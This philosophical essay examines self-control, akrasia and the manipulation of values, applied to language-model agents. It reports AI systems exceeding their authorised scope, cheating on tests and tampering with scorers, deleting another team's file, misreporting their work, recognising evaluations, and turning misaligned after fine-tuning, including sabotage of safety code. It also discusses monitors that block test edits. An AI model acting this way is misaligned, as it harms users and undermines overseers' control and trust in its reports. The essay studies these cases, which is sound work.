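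Psychologists describe what Tom does as cognitive control, the set of mental functions that keep behaviour directed at a goal when other responses compete with it. Bermúdez, following other researchers, divides it into three parts. Monitoring detects a conflict, such as Tom's growing desire for the bottle. Selection picks a strategy for dealing with it. Implementation carries out the strategy, for example by inhibiting a response (holding back a movement that has already begun to form) or by keeping the goal in working memory. People can also plan their responses. Someone who decides "if I pass the wine aisle, I will look at my list" has linked a response to a cue and will not have to invent one on the spot.

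Some strategies for resisting an impulse work much better than others. In Walter Mischel's experiments, four- and five-year-olds could eat one treat, often a marshmallow, immediately or wait for the experimenter to return and get two. Children who were told to think about how sweet and chewy it was waited less than 5 minutes on average. Those who thought of it as a fluffy cloud waited 13 minutes, and those who imagined it was only a picture waited 17.

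Results like these fit a view of self-control as a skill, whereas an older view treats it as a resource. Watzl, in *Self-control, attention, and how to live without special motivational powers*, describes the older view as the idea that the self has a "depletable pool of psychic energy". If so, people who have just used self-control on one task should do worse at the next, an effect Roy Baumeister and his colleagues called ego depletion. In 2010, Martin Hagger and colleagues combined the published experiments and found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations, which is substantial for psychology.

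Larger studies did not reproduce the ego-depletion effect. In 2016, Hagger and colleagues reported a test by 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants, which found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.15). In 2021, Kathleen Vohs and colleagues reported another by 36 laboratories with 3,531 participants, which found an effect of 0.06 that was not statistically significant. Short laboratory tasks therefore deplete self-control very little, if at all.

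The failed replications count against the theory that self-control draws on a resource that can be depleted. They do not show that people lack self-control, since the participants had to exert it to do the tasks. Neither Mele's nor Koi's definition implies that self-control weakens with use. The failed replications are a bigger problem for Holton, because he used research on depletion to support his claim that willpower is a separate faculty. The skill view is compatible with the results, although the absence of fatigue does not prove it.

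Bermúdez concludes from the skill view that people who are very good at self-control rarely need to resist temptations, because they learn to keep them from arising. If Tom were an expert at self-control, he would shop somewhere that doesn't sell wine.

In *Neurocognitive free will*, Hills (2019) adds that control does more than suppress responses. He distinguishes effortful processes, which are slow, conscious and easily disrupted by a second task, from automatic ones, which are fast and need no awareness. Effortful control lets a person keep a high-level goal while varying the means. For example, someone who wants coffee but has no milk can consider going to the shop or drinking it black. His evidence includes experiments in which people try to produce random sequences of numbers. Their sequences become more predictable when they also have to do a demanding memory task, which suggests that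 effortful control helps people depart from their habits.

Automatic behaviour is not always impulsive. An experienced driver brakes without deliberating, but would endorse braking if asked. *Agency* (2025), which treats action as a hierarchy of control systems, describes habits as running automatically until an emotional change or an unexpected change in context returns them to full control. A habit becomes an impulse when it keeps running after the agent's judgment would have stopped it.

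### The anti-akrasia chip

In *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip*, Ovenden (2018) argues against Fischer and Ravizza that taking responsibility for a reasons-responsive mechanism is not enough for guidance control. The argument uses the case of an agent fitted with a device meant to give her self-control. She acts intentionally, the mechanism that produces her action responds suitably to reasons, and she has taken responsibility for that mechanism, but intuitively she does not guide what she does.

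In an invented version of the case, a smoker named Ann has an implanted chip that detects her considered judgment and makes her follow it whenever she would otherwise act against it. At a party, she judges that she should not smoke but reaches for a cigarette anyway. The chip produces a decision to refuse, and her hand goes back to her lap. If she had judged that one cigarette was worth it, the chip would have let her smoke. The process therefore responds to reasons at least as well as her judgment does, and she chose to have the chip implanted.

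A defender of guidance control could point out that nobody directly controls her own neurons either. When an ordinary person refuses a cigarette, processes she knows nothing about carry out the refusal, and it is not obvious why silicon should make a difference. Bermúdez's comparison with a driverless car suggests an answer. A passenger who chooses the destination and presses a button has some part in the journey, but she doesn't control the speed, the braking or how the car responds to pedestrians. Tom did control such details, since he noticed that one strategy was failing and tried another. Ann has nothing left to do once she has made her judgment, because the chip does the rest.

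On this view, outside restraint can still support self-control if the agent has to do some of the resisting. A nicotine patch weakens a craving, but the smoker still has to resist what remains. If a chip only sounded an alarm, Ann would have to do all the refusing herself. On an evening when she refuses on her own and the chip never intervenes, she fully controls herself, just as Jones fully decided for himself while Black looked on.

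The delivery company could restrain its coding agent in comparable ways. Locking the test file would block the edit whatever the agent judged, even if new contracts made the edit right. A separate program, close to Ann's chip, could compare each command with the judgment the agent had just written and block any command that conflicted with it. Fine-tuning could make the model itself less likely to attempt the edit. It also comes from outside, but it changes the process that makes the choice.

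One could reasonably count the checking program as part of the agent, so that the restraint comes from inside. Human brains also divide monitoring and acting between different parts. The model's response to a blocked edit then matters. If the model returns to the fault in the program, the checking program has the same role as Tom's husband. If the model looks for another way to alter the file, the whole system is reliable only as long as the checking program catches every attempt.

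### What an impulse could be in a machine

Language-model agents have at least three tendencies that might qualify as impulses, because they can bypass the agent's judgment or go against it.

One impulse in language models is to continue a pattern because it is already in the text. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 models records of a game in which a player presses one of ten buttons to earn rewards. They repeated the last choice in the record up to 100 times. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when that button gave poor rewards. The 27-billion-parameter model did so 14% of the time. The smallest model's behaviour looks like a habit that runs without judgment. The habit would conflict with a judgment only if the model first wrote that another button was better.

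Another impulse is to take a shortcut that training rewarded. If the coding agent was rewarded for passing tests by any means, it may have a strong tendency to edit test files. An agent that never judges this to be wrong is doing what it learned to do. But if it writes that the tests record agreed prices and must stay as they are, and then changes them, its impulse conflicts with its judgment.

The third is yielding to a user. Suppose the agent warns an employee that editing the tests would overcharge customers, the employee insists, and the agent makes the edit. If the agent now says that the employee was right, its judgment has changed, and we can ask whether it changed for a good reason. The models that gave way to pleading friends in Porter's dilemmas seem to have changed their judgment. If the agent still thinks the edit is a mistake but believes the decision belongs to the employee,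 it is no more weak-willed than a clerk who carries out a lawful instruction she disagrees with. The agent acts against its own judgment only if it concludes that it should refuse, all things considered, and then complies.

To look for such conflicts, the company could copy a session just before the agent acts, ask the copy what it should do all things considered, and let the original continue. Because only the copy is asked, the question can't influence the original's action. A single mismatch between the answer and the action could be chance, but repeated mismatches that always favour the same shortcut would suggest an impulse.

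### Resistance without feeling

One objection is that none of this involves temptation. Tom feels drawn to the bottle and has to make an effort to leave it alone. If a language model feels nothing, it has nothing to resist, and talk of its impulses is only a metaphor.

A reply is possible because Koi defines self-control by its function, which is to align behaviour with intention despite a competing motivation. That motivation doesn't have to be felt. Koi describes picking up a phone to text a family member, seeing a notification and reading an administrator's newsletter "without a second thought". There was no struggle or craving, but something other than the intention took over. Frankfurt also allows for desires that a person does not feel.

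The reply works for control but does not answer the whole objection. On Bermúdez's account, the feeling of mental effort signals how well a person's strategy is working. A machine would need some other signal to detect that its restraint was about to fail. Feeling may also affect how much credit someone deserves for resisting.

Self-control also does not apply when an agent has too little inner conflict. Aristotle distinguished the virtuous person, who has no bad desires, from the self-controlled person, who has them and resists them. A coding agent with no tendency to edit tests would be neither akratic nor self-controlled in this respect. It could still be under guided control if its values directed how it repaired the code.

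### Computing the best move and making another

Schmied and colleagues tested directly whether a model does what its own calculations favour. They gave the largest Gemma 2 model 64 versions of the button game, each with 50 presses. The player has to balance pressing the best button found so far against trying others that might be better.

A standard method for this, the upper confidence bound, scores each button by adding a bonus for uncertainty to its average reward. In a common version, the bonus is the square root of 2 ln(*t*)/*n*, where *t* is the total number of presses and *n* is the number of presses of that button. Suppose the red button has given an average reward of 0.6 over 16 presses, and the blue button 0.3 over 4. Red's score is 0.6 + 0.61 = 1.21, and blue's is 0.3 + 1.22 = 1.52. The player should press blue next, because she knows so little about it that its bonus outweighs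 its lower average. If there were a button she had never pressed, she should press that one first.

Schmied and colleagues asked the model to write out the method, calculate the scores and then act on them. Its calculations gave the right button 87% of the time. Even then, the model chose the greedy option (the highest-scoring button it had already tried) 58% of the time and the best button only 21% of the time. The researchers call this the knowing-doing gap.

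The gap resembles akrasia in that a particular tendency seems to have competed with the result of the model's calculation. If the model had merely lost track of its calculation, its wrong choices should have been scattered over the buttons, but most of them were greedy. In Hills's terms, the model kept exploiting what it had found when its goal required it to explore.

However, the model calculated the scores because it was instructed to. Calculating a correct score is different from judging that pressing the button would be best, all things considered. The model may have failed to connect the calculation with the choice, much as a student can solve an equation and then tick the wrong box. It is more like Aristotle's sleeper, who has knowledge but does not use it, than the smoker who gives in.

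When the researchers had the model try every button at the start, it almost matched the standard method, so it could choose well once nothing was left to explore. Further training, in which the 2-billion-parameter model learned from the rewards that followed its own written reasoning, also made it explore more and copy frequent choices less. In records with ten repetitions or fewer, it chose the most frequent button 35% of the time, down from 70%. It still performed worse than the standard method after this training.

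Gemma 2 is small and old by the standards of late 2026, and Schmied and colleagues call for research on frontier models. Their result shows that a language model can write correct reasoning and then fail to take the action it supports, but not how often this happens in current agents.

### Cheating the score

Newer models have had much more training that rewards results, which could either close the gap or strengthen their tendency to take shortcuts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each variant runs five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

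OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. Gray Swan (2026) says it funds its public tests itself, though it also does private evaluations for AI developers.

We can infer a strong tendency to take shortcuts from a high rate, but not which of the smokers the agent resembles. In one run that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. If the agent never checked whether anyone needed the file, it did not know better. If it knew that someone did and saw nothing wrong with deleting the file, it had bad values or none. The deletion would be a candidate for akrasia only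 if the agent had concluded that it should leave the file alone. Even then, we would need evidence that it could have acted on that conclusion, such as runs in which it did.

A low rate of cheating is also ambiguous, because GPT-6.2 Astra may restrain a tendency to cheat or may hardly have one. Either would be good for users, but only the first would be self-control.

### Leaving the authorised scope

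On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond the task a user had authorised, without checking first. It also behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done.

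This is evidence of disobedience, which is different from akrasia. Someone else sets an agent's authorised scope, and an agent that exceeds it may have misunderstood the limit or judged that finishing the task mattered more. In the second case, it acts on its own judgment, however bad, as a civil disobedient does. Conversely, if the coding agent concludes that it should refuse to edit the tests and then gives in to the employee, it is obedient and akratic, like Bruce when he follows his friends into the house.

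Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports a detail that fits Koi's view of self-control better than Mele's. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to "model laziness", the tendency to slacken when a task becomes difficult, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. An agent that keeps working towards its intention despite obstacles has more self-control in Koi's sense. If it intends to finish the task by any means, the extra self-control makes it more likely to go beyond what it is authorised to do.

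The closest case to akrasia comes from tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulations the model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. Those grounds make the case hard to classify. If they changed the model's overall judgment, it acted on a poor judgment, which is not akrasia. People who give in to temptation often make similar excuses, and Holton would say that the agent abandoned a resolution too easily, if it had formed one. To help classify the case, a tester could remove the excuse, for instance by stating that the action was harmful and forbidden. If the model still went ahead while calling the action wrong, the excuse would not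 explain its behavior.

Tests of restraint also give conflicting results. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether models exceed their scope when a task is difficult or impossible. The company reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Yet Mint reports that in the Institute's simulations GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks. Neither result shows how much self-control a model has in general, just as being disciplined about money doesn't show that a person is disciplined about food.

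OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, nearly two months after it held back the previous version, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In an assessment quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says the new model performs similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers and users intend). But it is more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work, and it shows more signs of recognising when someone is testing it. Looking for akrasia (acting against one's own better judgment) in a machine involves comparing what it does with what it says it should do, so this model's account of its own conduct needs independent checking, even though it has the lowest published rate of cheating.

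## Whether trained values can be the agent's own

Self-control helps an agent act on its values, but someone else may have put those values there. If the brainwashed Allison resisted every distraction while walking her dog, she would only be carrying out the brainwasher's plan more reliably. Fischer and Ravizza exclude such cases by requiring that the agent own the mechanism behind her action. This condition seems hard for machines to meet, since engineers deliberately train language models to have certain values.

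### Taking responsibility for a mechanism

On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, people come to own a mechanism by "taking responsibility" for it. The phrase suggests a public act, such as an apology, but they mean the gradual acquisition of certain beliefs about oneself, typically during a moral education. Fischer lists three conditions:

1. The agent sees herself as the source of her behaviour, in the sense that her choices and actions have effects in the world.
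2. She accepts that other people may fairly respond to what she does with attitudes such as resentment and gratitude.
3. She bases both of these views on the evidence, in an appropriate way.

A child learns that her actions have effects when she pushes a cup off a table and it breaks. She learns that she can be blamed for some of those effects when her parents get angry about a cup she pushed but not about one she dropped. If a neuroscientist had implanted both beliefs in her instead, she would meet the first two conditions but not the third. A sailor who knows that his rudder is broken fails the first condition because he does not believe that turning the wheel steers the boat.

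Mele objects to the second condition with the case of Phil, who visits London, where the philosopher Ted Honderich convinces him that he is not a fair target for blame. Phil is otherwise an ordinary, competent adult. On the original theory, he is no longer morally responsible, and it would be strange if people could escape blame by accepting a philosophical argument. Fischer is unsure about Phil but is willing to drop the second condition and keep the other two.

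Without the second condition, a machine could own its mechanism more easily. The coding agent would need to represent its edits as causes of what customers pay, which it could learn from records of charges before and after each repair. Writing "I take full responsibility" would do little to show that the agent owns its mechanism. If the developer trained the agent to write that sentence because it reassures users, the agent fails the evidence condition even if the sentence expresses some sort of belief.

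However, none of the three conditions directly concerns where the agent's values came from.

### Beth's new values

Mele's best-known case concerns this question, and *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2016) quotes it in full. Beth is a talented philosopher who values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has refined over many years. A colleague works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost every minute. Their dean wants Beth to be like the colleague. When he fails to persuade her, he hires psychologists to work out the colleague's hierarchy of values and brainwashers to install it in Beth, erasing every value that competes with it. Beth now works the same long hours and loves them. When she reflects critically on her new life, she fully approves of it.

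The two women now have the same values and would reach the same conclusions about those values, so any theory based only on an agent's present psychology must treat them alike. Beth passes Frankfurt's test because she wants to be moved by her desire to work, and Watson's because she acts on what she judges worth doing. Mele nevertheless concludes that the colleague is autonomous and Beth is not.

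Mele explains this by arguing that Beth's new values are compelled. A value is practically unsheddable if the agent's own psychology prevents her from creating conditions in which she could get rid of it or greatly weaken it. He holds that an agent does not possess a value authentically if she is compelled to have it and did not arrange the compulsion herself. If Beth had hired the brainwashers because she wanted to get more done, this condition would not disqualify her new values.

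Fischer and Ravizza can agree that Beth lacks guidance control when she first returns to her desk, because she has not taken responsibility for the new mechanism. But suppose a year passes, and she sees that her new way of deciding produces books and that her friends resent the dinners she misses. She could now meet all three of their conditions, though her values are still exactly the ones the dean had implanted. Either a year of ordinary living can make implanted values one's own, or the conditions are too weak. The first answer is not absurd, since people do grow into lives that others chose for them, but on Mele's view it depends on whether Beth could have rejected the values during that year.

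### Professor Plum

Derk Pereboom uses manipulation to attack compatibilism as a whole. In each of his four cases, Professor Plum kills a woman named White for his own advantage, and he meets the conditions that compatibilists usually set. He wants to have the desire he acts on, and he would have acted differently if the reasons had been different enough. Only the cause of his reasoning changes:

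1. Just before Plum considers what to do, neuroscientists press a button that makes him reason very selfishly. They know that this will lead him to kill White, and he would not have killed her otherwise.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, and this now guarantees the same decision.
3. Plum's family and community trained him to reason selfishly when he was too young to prevent it.
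4. Plum had a normal upbringing, in a deterministic world where he was always going to reason selfishly and kill White.

The argument has three premises: Plum is not responsible when the neuroscientists press the button; no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that matters to responsibility; and if determinism is true, everybody is in the same position as the Plum with the normal upbringing. The first two premises imply that this last Plum is not responsible either, and all three imply that nobody is responsible if determinism is true. Pereboom holds that Plum is not responsible in any of the cases because causes beyond his control settle his decision.

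Demetriou (2010), in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*, notes that all manipulation arguments depend on a similarity between the effects of manipulation and those of determinism. Pereboom is a sceptic about free will, but he does not conclude that determinism is false. According to *Precis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, he is a sceptic because he thinks that libertarians could in principle describe the right kind of control, but that it does not fit our best physical theories. He still believes that people could live well without free will.

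The first premise needs more support than it often gets. An explanation of the argument published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, imagines a device that controls a person's motor cortex while convincing her that she is making the decisions. Almost anyone would agree that she is unfree. But the device bypasses her reasoning, whereas Plum reasons about his situation and acts on the result, so her lack of freedom does not by itself show that he is unfree.

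### History or present structure

Compatibilists who think history matters reject the second premise. They agree that the Plum with the button is not responsible, and look for a difference between him and the ordinary Plum. In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Buckareff argues that when the process leading to an action runs through somebody else's intervention in this way, the action is not an exercise of the person's own intentional agency. An ordinary deterministic process involves no such intervention.

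This explains well the case in which neuroscientists press a button to change Plum's reasoning, but it is less clear how it would apply if they had programmed him decades earlier, because no one is intervening by the time he meets White. Pereboom could start his argument with the early programming, and anyone who thinks responsibility depends on an agent's history would have to explain why that programming excuses Plum when a harsh upbringing does not.

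Compatibilists who think only present structure matters reject the first premise instead. McKenna runs the argument backwards, starting with the ordinary Plum, whom a compatibilist has no reason to consider unfree. If neighbouring cases do not differ in any way that matters, a compatibilist has no reason to consider Plum unfree in the button case either. Frankfurt likewise holds that it makes no difference how a person came to have the desires she identifies with.

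On this view, Beth is just as responsible as her colleague for neglecting her friends. That is hard to accept. Part of the discomfort may come from the wrong the dean did her, and we can blame him for that without settling whether she now acts freely. But that does not explain all of the discomfort, because the old Beth had considered a life like this one and had reasons for refusing it, which nobody answered. History seems to matter in her case because the dean overrode a standpoint she already had. Plum had no such standpoint when the neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life, and neither does a language model before training.

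### The argument that engineering rules out ownership

Language models have counterparts to most of Plum's cases. Experimenters who edit a model's activations while it makes a decision, as Okcu and colleagues did, resemble the neuroscientists with the button. A developer who fine-tunes a model before release resembles the neuroscientists who programmed Plum early in his life. The delivery company employees who correct the coding agent's work, and so affect the notes it saves, are a little like Plum's community.

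On the structural view, the coding agent's origins do not matter. If the goal of keeping charges equal to agreed prices now governs what the agent does, in the ways that Frankfurt, Watson or Bratman require, then the goal is its own, even if a developer put it there last month. On the historical view, the origins might matter a great deal. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) argue in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* that such origins rule out responsibility altogether.

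Many philosophers have named some capacity that robots lack, such as feelings or the ability to suffer punishment. Hakli and Mäkelä think this invites roboticists to reply that they will build the capacity into the next generation. They therefore grant, for the sake of argument, that engineers could build every capacity moral agency requires, including consciousness and the ability to reflect on values. As they set it out in the 2016 version, the rest of the argument runs roughly as follows:

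1. An agent is morally responsible only if it is autonomous.
2. It is not autonomous with respect to a value that it is under a compulsion to have and did not arrange to have.
3. A robot needs some engineered objective, such as a reward function (a rule that scores outcomes), or it would have no motivation to do anything, even to learn.
4. The robot cannot shed this objective, which guides everything it later learns.
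5. The robot is therefore not responsible for actions that stem from the objective.

The argument also applies to a robot that never had other values. Mele imagines a devil who creates an agent with values it cannot shed. The agent had no earlier capacity to control its mental life, so the devil bypasses nothing, but Mele thinks we can still reasonably regard the values as compelled. He extends this to agents that already exist but do not yet have that capacity when somebody engineers their values.

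The step about reward functions does not fit language models well. Rewards adjust the model's parameters only during training. Afterwards the model usually receives no rewards and contains no rule for calculating them, but it keeps the tendencies they produced. Natural selection shaped human desires in a comparable way, yet few people want to leave as many descendants as possible. Hakli and Mäkelä could restate the argument in terms of those tendencies, but they would then have to show that a trained model can't shed them. That would have to be tested by experiment, whereas a robot that always maximises its reward function is unable to shed it almost by definition.

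### Design as covert manipulation

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He distinguishes the options a person has from her ability to choose among them. She may still be responsible if someone secretly limits her options, as Black does to Jones. But if a manipulator alters her beliefs and desires so that she cannot conceive of leaving a neighbour alone, the choice to harm him is no longer hers. Kane calls this covert nonconstraining control, in which the victim does what she wants but someone else has determined what she wants.

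Courtenage argues that design does the same to a machine. People build machines to achieve a goal, and a design is useless to them unless they can be sure the machine will pursue that goal. The design must therefore fix what the machine wants as well as what it can do. He argues that adding randomness doesn't change this, because the designers also decided that the machine should use randomness and act on the result. Letting the machine rewrite its own code doesn't change it either, because the machine would judge each change by the standards of its original design.

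Companies are also artificial, and Courtenage wants to hold them responsible. He argues that manipulation excuses an agent only when it is total, and that a company is only partly manipulated because its members have wills of their own, which its founding documents do not determine.

Courtenage takes more seriously the objection that engineers might steer a robot so weakly that it is free enough to be responsible. They might, for example, give it only the general goal of making people happy by being happy itself, with a rough definition of happiness, and leave it to learn the rest from the happy people it meets. Courtenage thinks there could be a threshold for how weak the steering must be, but he does not say where it lies or how to measure it.

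Courtenage says that only total manipulation excuses a company, and it is not clear that a language model's training meets that threshold. A developer chooses the text for pretraining mainly so that the model will predict text well, and the text contains the arguments of millions of people who disagree about what is valuable. Much of what the model absorbs from them was not part of anyone's plan for it. The fine-tuning that follows is much closer to the manipulation Courtenage has in mind. Even fine-tuning need not be covert, since some developers publish the principles they train for and a model can read them. But knowing about a manipulation does not end it. Beth might learn that the dean paid to have her brainwashed and still be unable to want her old life back.

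### Genes and upbringing

An obvious reply to both arguments is that nobody chooses the values they start with. Genes and parents give a child desires and values long before she can assess them. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that a certain kind of influence undermines autonomy, and that robots undergo it while human beings normally do not. They do not say exactly what distinguishes this kind of influence, and there are several possibilities.

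Engineers give a machine certain values deliberately, while no one chooses the values that come from genes, but this difference does not seem to decide whether the machine's values are its own. Parents also intend to make their children honest, and honest adults do not seem unfree for that reason. And values can fail to be an agent's own even if no one intended them, since if a lightning strike had rearranged Beth's values exactly as the brainwashers did, the new values would be no more her own. Hakli and Mäkelä accept this point, because they follow Mele in allowing that the source of a compulsion need not be an agent. But this raises a problem for their view. An infant's hunger and fear of pain are also unsheddable values that she did not arrange, and we do not excuse adults for every action that stems from such drives.

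Parents can't set a child's hierarchy of values precisely, but precision doesn't seem to be what makes a manipulated person unfree. Mele has a case that isolates precision. A goddess named Diana, who knows everything about her deterministic world, creates a zygote so that the resulting man, Ernie, will perform a certain action thirty years later. Ernie grows up and deliberates like anybody else. If the exactness of Diana's plan makes him unfree, then an identical man whose zygote formed by chance would be free, even though the two men live identical lives. Some people accept that result. It seems more plausible that Diana's precision makes her responsible for a great deal without making Ernie any less free. Similarly, a brainwasher who tried to make Beth industrious and instead gave her a passion for gardening would have wronged her just as badly.

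Reversibility can't explain why people would own their values more than machines do. Engineers can often undo a round of fine-tuning by restoring an earlier copy of the parameters, whereas a childhood is permanent. If permanence took away ownership, people would have less of it than machines. Reversal by the agent itself would help, but that is a form of the last candidate, the chance to revise.

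Hakli and Mäkelä's own example shows why the ability to revise values matters. A soldier's son absorbs his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of bloodshed he grows uncomfortable, goes through a crisis, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. They say this is harder to imagine of a robot than of a man. The man's values became his own because he could test them against what he saw and drop the ones that failed. If he had kept some after the same scrutiny, those would have been his own too. Beth could not test her values this way because the brainwashers had arranged for her reflection to support whatever they installed.

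Courtenage would reply that a machine can revise its design only by using that design. This is true, but the mercenary could also judge his old values only by others he already had, perhaps a horror of suffering that his father never managed to stamp out. Watson said the same of people in general. If this regress prevents machines from ever owning their values, it also prevents human beings from owning theirs, and Courtenage does not think it does. The ability to revise values from within also comes in degrees, so it fits his idea of a threshold better than it fits a sharp division between people and artefacts.

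We can ask whether a particular agent has this ability. Suppose fine-tuning has made the coding agent treat every agreed price as final, and it then learns through its work that some customers agreed to a price only because of a misprint. The agent might apply the rule anyway, or it might conclude that the rule leads to unfair results in such cases, tell the company, and treat later misprints differently. If it also asked for further training to weaken the rule because of this unfairness, it would have helped to arrange its new values, as Beth would have if she had hired the brainwashers herself.

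### What counts as the agent's experience

The fourth condition of guided control is that an agent should come to hold its values partly through experience. Several things might count as such experience for a language-model agent, and the agent contributes more to some than to others.

Pretraining supplies far more material than any human life, but the material comes from other people's experience. The model predicts the next word of a sailor's diary without having been to sea, and its predictions have no consequences for anyone it could care about. At the start there is also no agent to assess what is being learned, as in infancy or when a child acquires a first language and the prejudices it carries. Pretraining gives a model something to reflect with, which the mercenary also needed, but it does not make any particular value the model's own.

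Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely, is closer to how people learn from the consequences of their actions. The coding agent tries a repair, the tests pass or fail, and the outcome changes what it does next time. But someone else decides which outcomes count as success. Rewarding any passing test would reinforce the shortcut as much as the careful repair. A person who gets away with cheating can at least notice that she is becoming a cheat and dislike the change.

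The right comparison depends on the stage of training. Early on, the model has no capacities for the engineers to bypass, so Mele's devil is the closer case. By the end, the model may be able to weigh considerations and criticise its own plans. Further fine-tuning that changes its values without engaging those abilities looks more like what happened to Beth.

Saved notes come closer to meeting Mele's condition. The coding agent's note about the altered test records a lesson from its own work. The agent can compare the note with new cases and delete it if it proves wrong, so the lesson is sheddable. But a note has only as much influence as the trained parameters give it. Similarly, Beth could keep a diary full of reasons to leave the office by six, but she would dismiss them all because of her implanted values.

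Within a single session, the agent can also learn from documents, errors and corrections without any change to its parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that this cannot revise a system's values, because the learning lasts only as long as the session and every new session begins from the same trained dispositions. That is a fair description of a model without memory, but an agent that saves its lessons and reads them in later sessions builds up a limited history. How far such a history could override the agent's trained dispositions is an open question.

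### Narrow training with broad effects

Experiments on fine-tuning suggest that developers, unlike Mele's brainwashers, often do not know exactly which values they are installing. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with security flaws, without mentioning them. The examples did not discuss ethics. Yet about 20% of the new model's answers to a selected set of open questions on unrelated subjects were misaligned. It said, for instance, that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. In the version *Nature* published in January 2026, the rate reached 50% in some cases.

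In a control experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant supplied the same kind of code, but the broad change did not appear, so flawed code alone was not enough to cause it. The model seems to have learned something about the sort of assistant that would secretly give flawed code to a person who trusted it, and to have carried that over to other subjects.

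MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a related effect with reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on real tasks where those methods worked. After learning to cheat, the model also tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project in 12% of runs. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared.

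These results make it harder to argue that the engineers' intentions are what prevent trained values from being the model's own. The engineers didn't want a model that talks about enslaving people. If intended values belonged to the engineers and unintended ones to the model, the model's hostility would be more its own than its honesty, which is hard to believe. Both came from a training process that the model had no part in directing.

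The comparison with Beth is closer in how the values were changed but weaker in what resulted. Before the extra training, GPT-4o could already explain why it is wrong to hide a security flaw from a user. The fine-tuning changed its behavior without rebutting that explanation, just as the brainwashers changed Beth without rebutting her reasons. But Beth's new values form a whole that she endorses whenever she reflects, while the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers in only about a fifth of its replies to the same questions. That looks more like a second tendency competing with the first than a replaced hierarchy of values. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI support this reading in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to a "toxic persona", and a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore the model's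 earlier conduct.

The control experiment may be some evidence that a model interprets its training, as a person draws conclusions about her character from what she finds herself doing. But a person who notices such a pattern can decide to break it, and these experiments gave the model no opportunity to do so. A suitable experiment would show the model the training examples beforehand, let it object to them, and record whether the objection changed what it became.

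### Optimising against a fixed reward

Spizzirri thinks the problem is more fundamental than the choice of examples. In the usual method of reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and its predictions serve as a reward that stays fixed while the main model trains. Spizzirri argues that optimising against this reward makes a system sensitive to the score rather than to the values it was supposed to represent. Such a system may fit the functional description of reasons-responsiveness, he says, but lack the process that constitutes it. In his view, real reasons-responsiveness would require an ongoing connection to the human practice of arguing about values and revising them.

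He draws an analogy with arithmetic. A lookup table that gives "2" for "1+1" simulates addition, while a calculator really adds, because their internal organisation differs even though their outputs are the same. He is right about this, and it is a good reason not to rely on tests that resemble the training data. But the analogy counts against his conclusion, because the calculator is as fixed as the table, and nobody updates its circuits in response to mathematical practice. It adds because its mechanism gives the right sum for numbers its makers never listed. By the same standard, a model with frozen parameters would respond to reasons if its mechanism tracked them in cases its training never covered.

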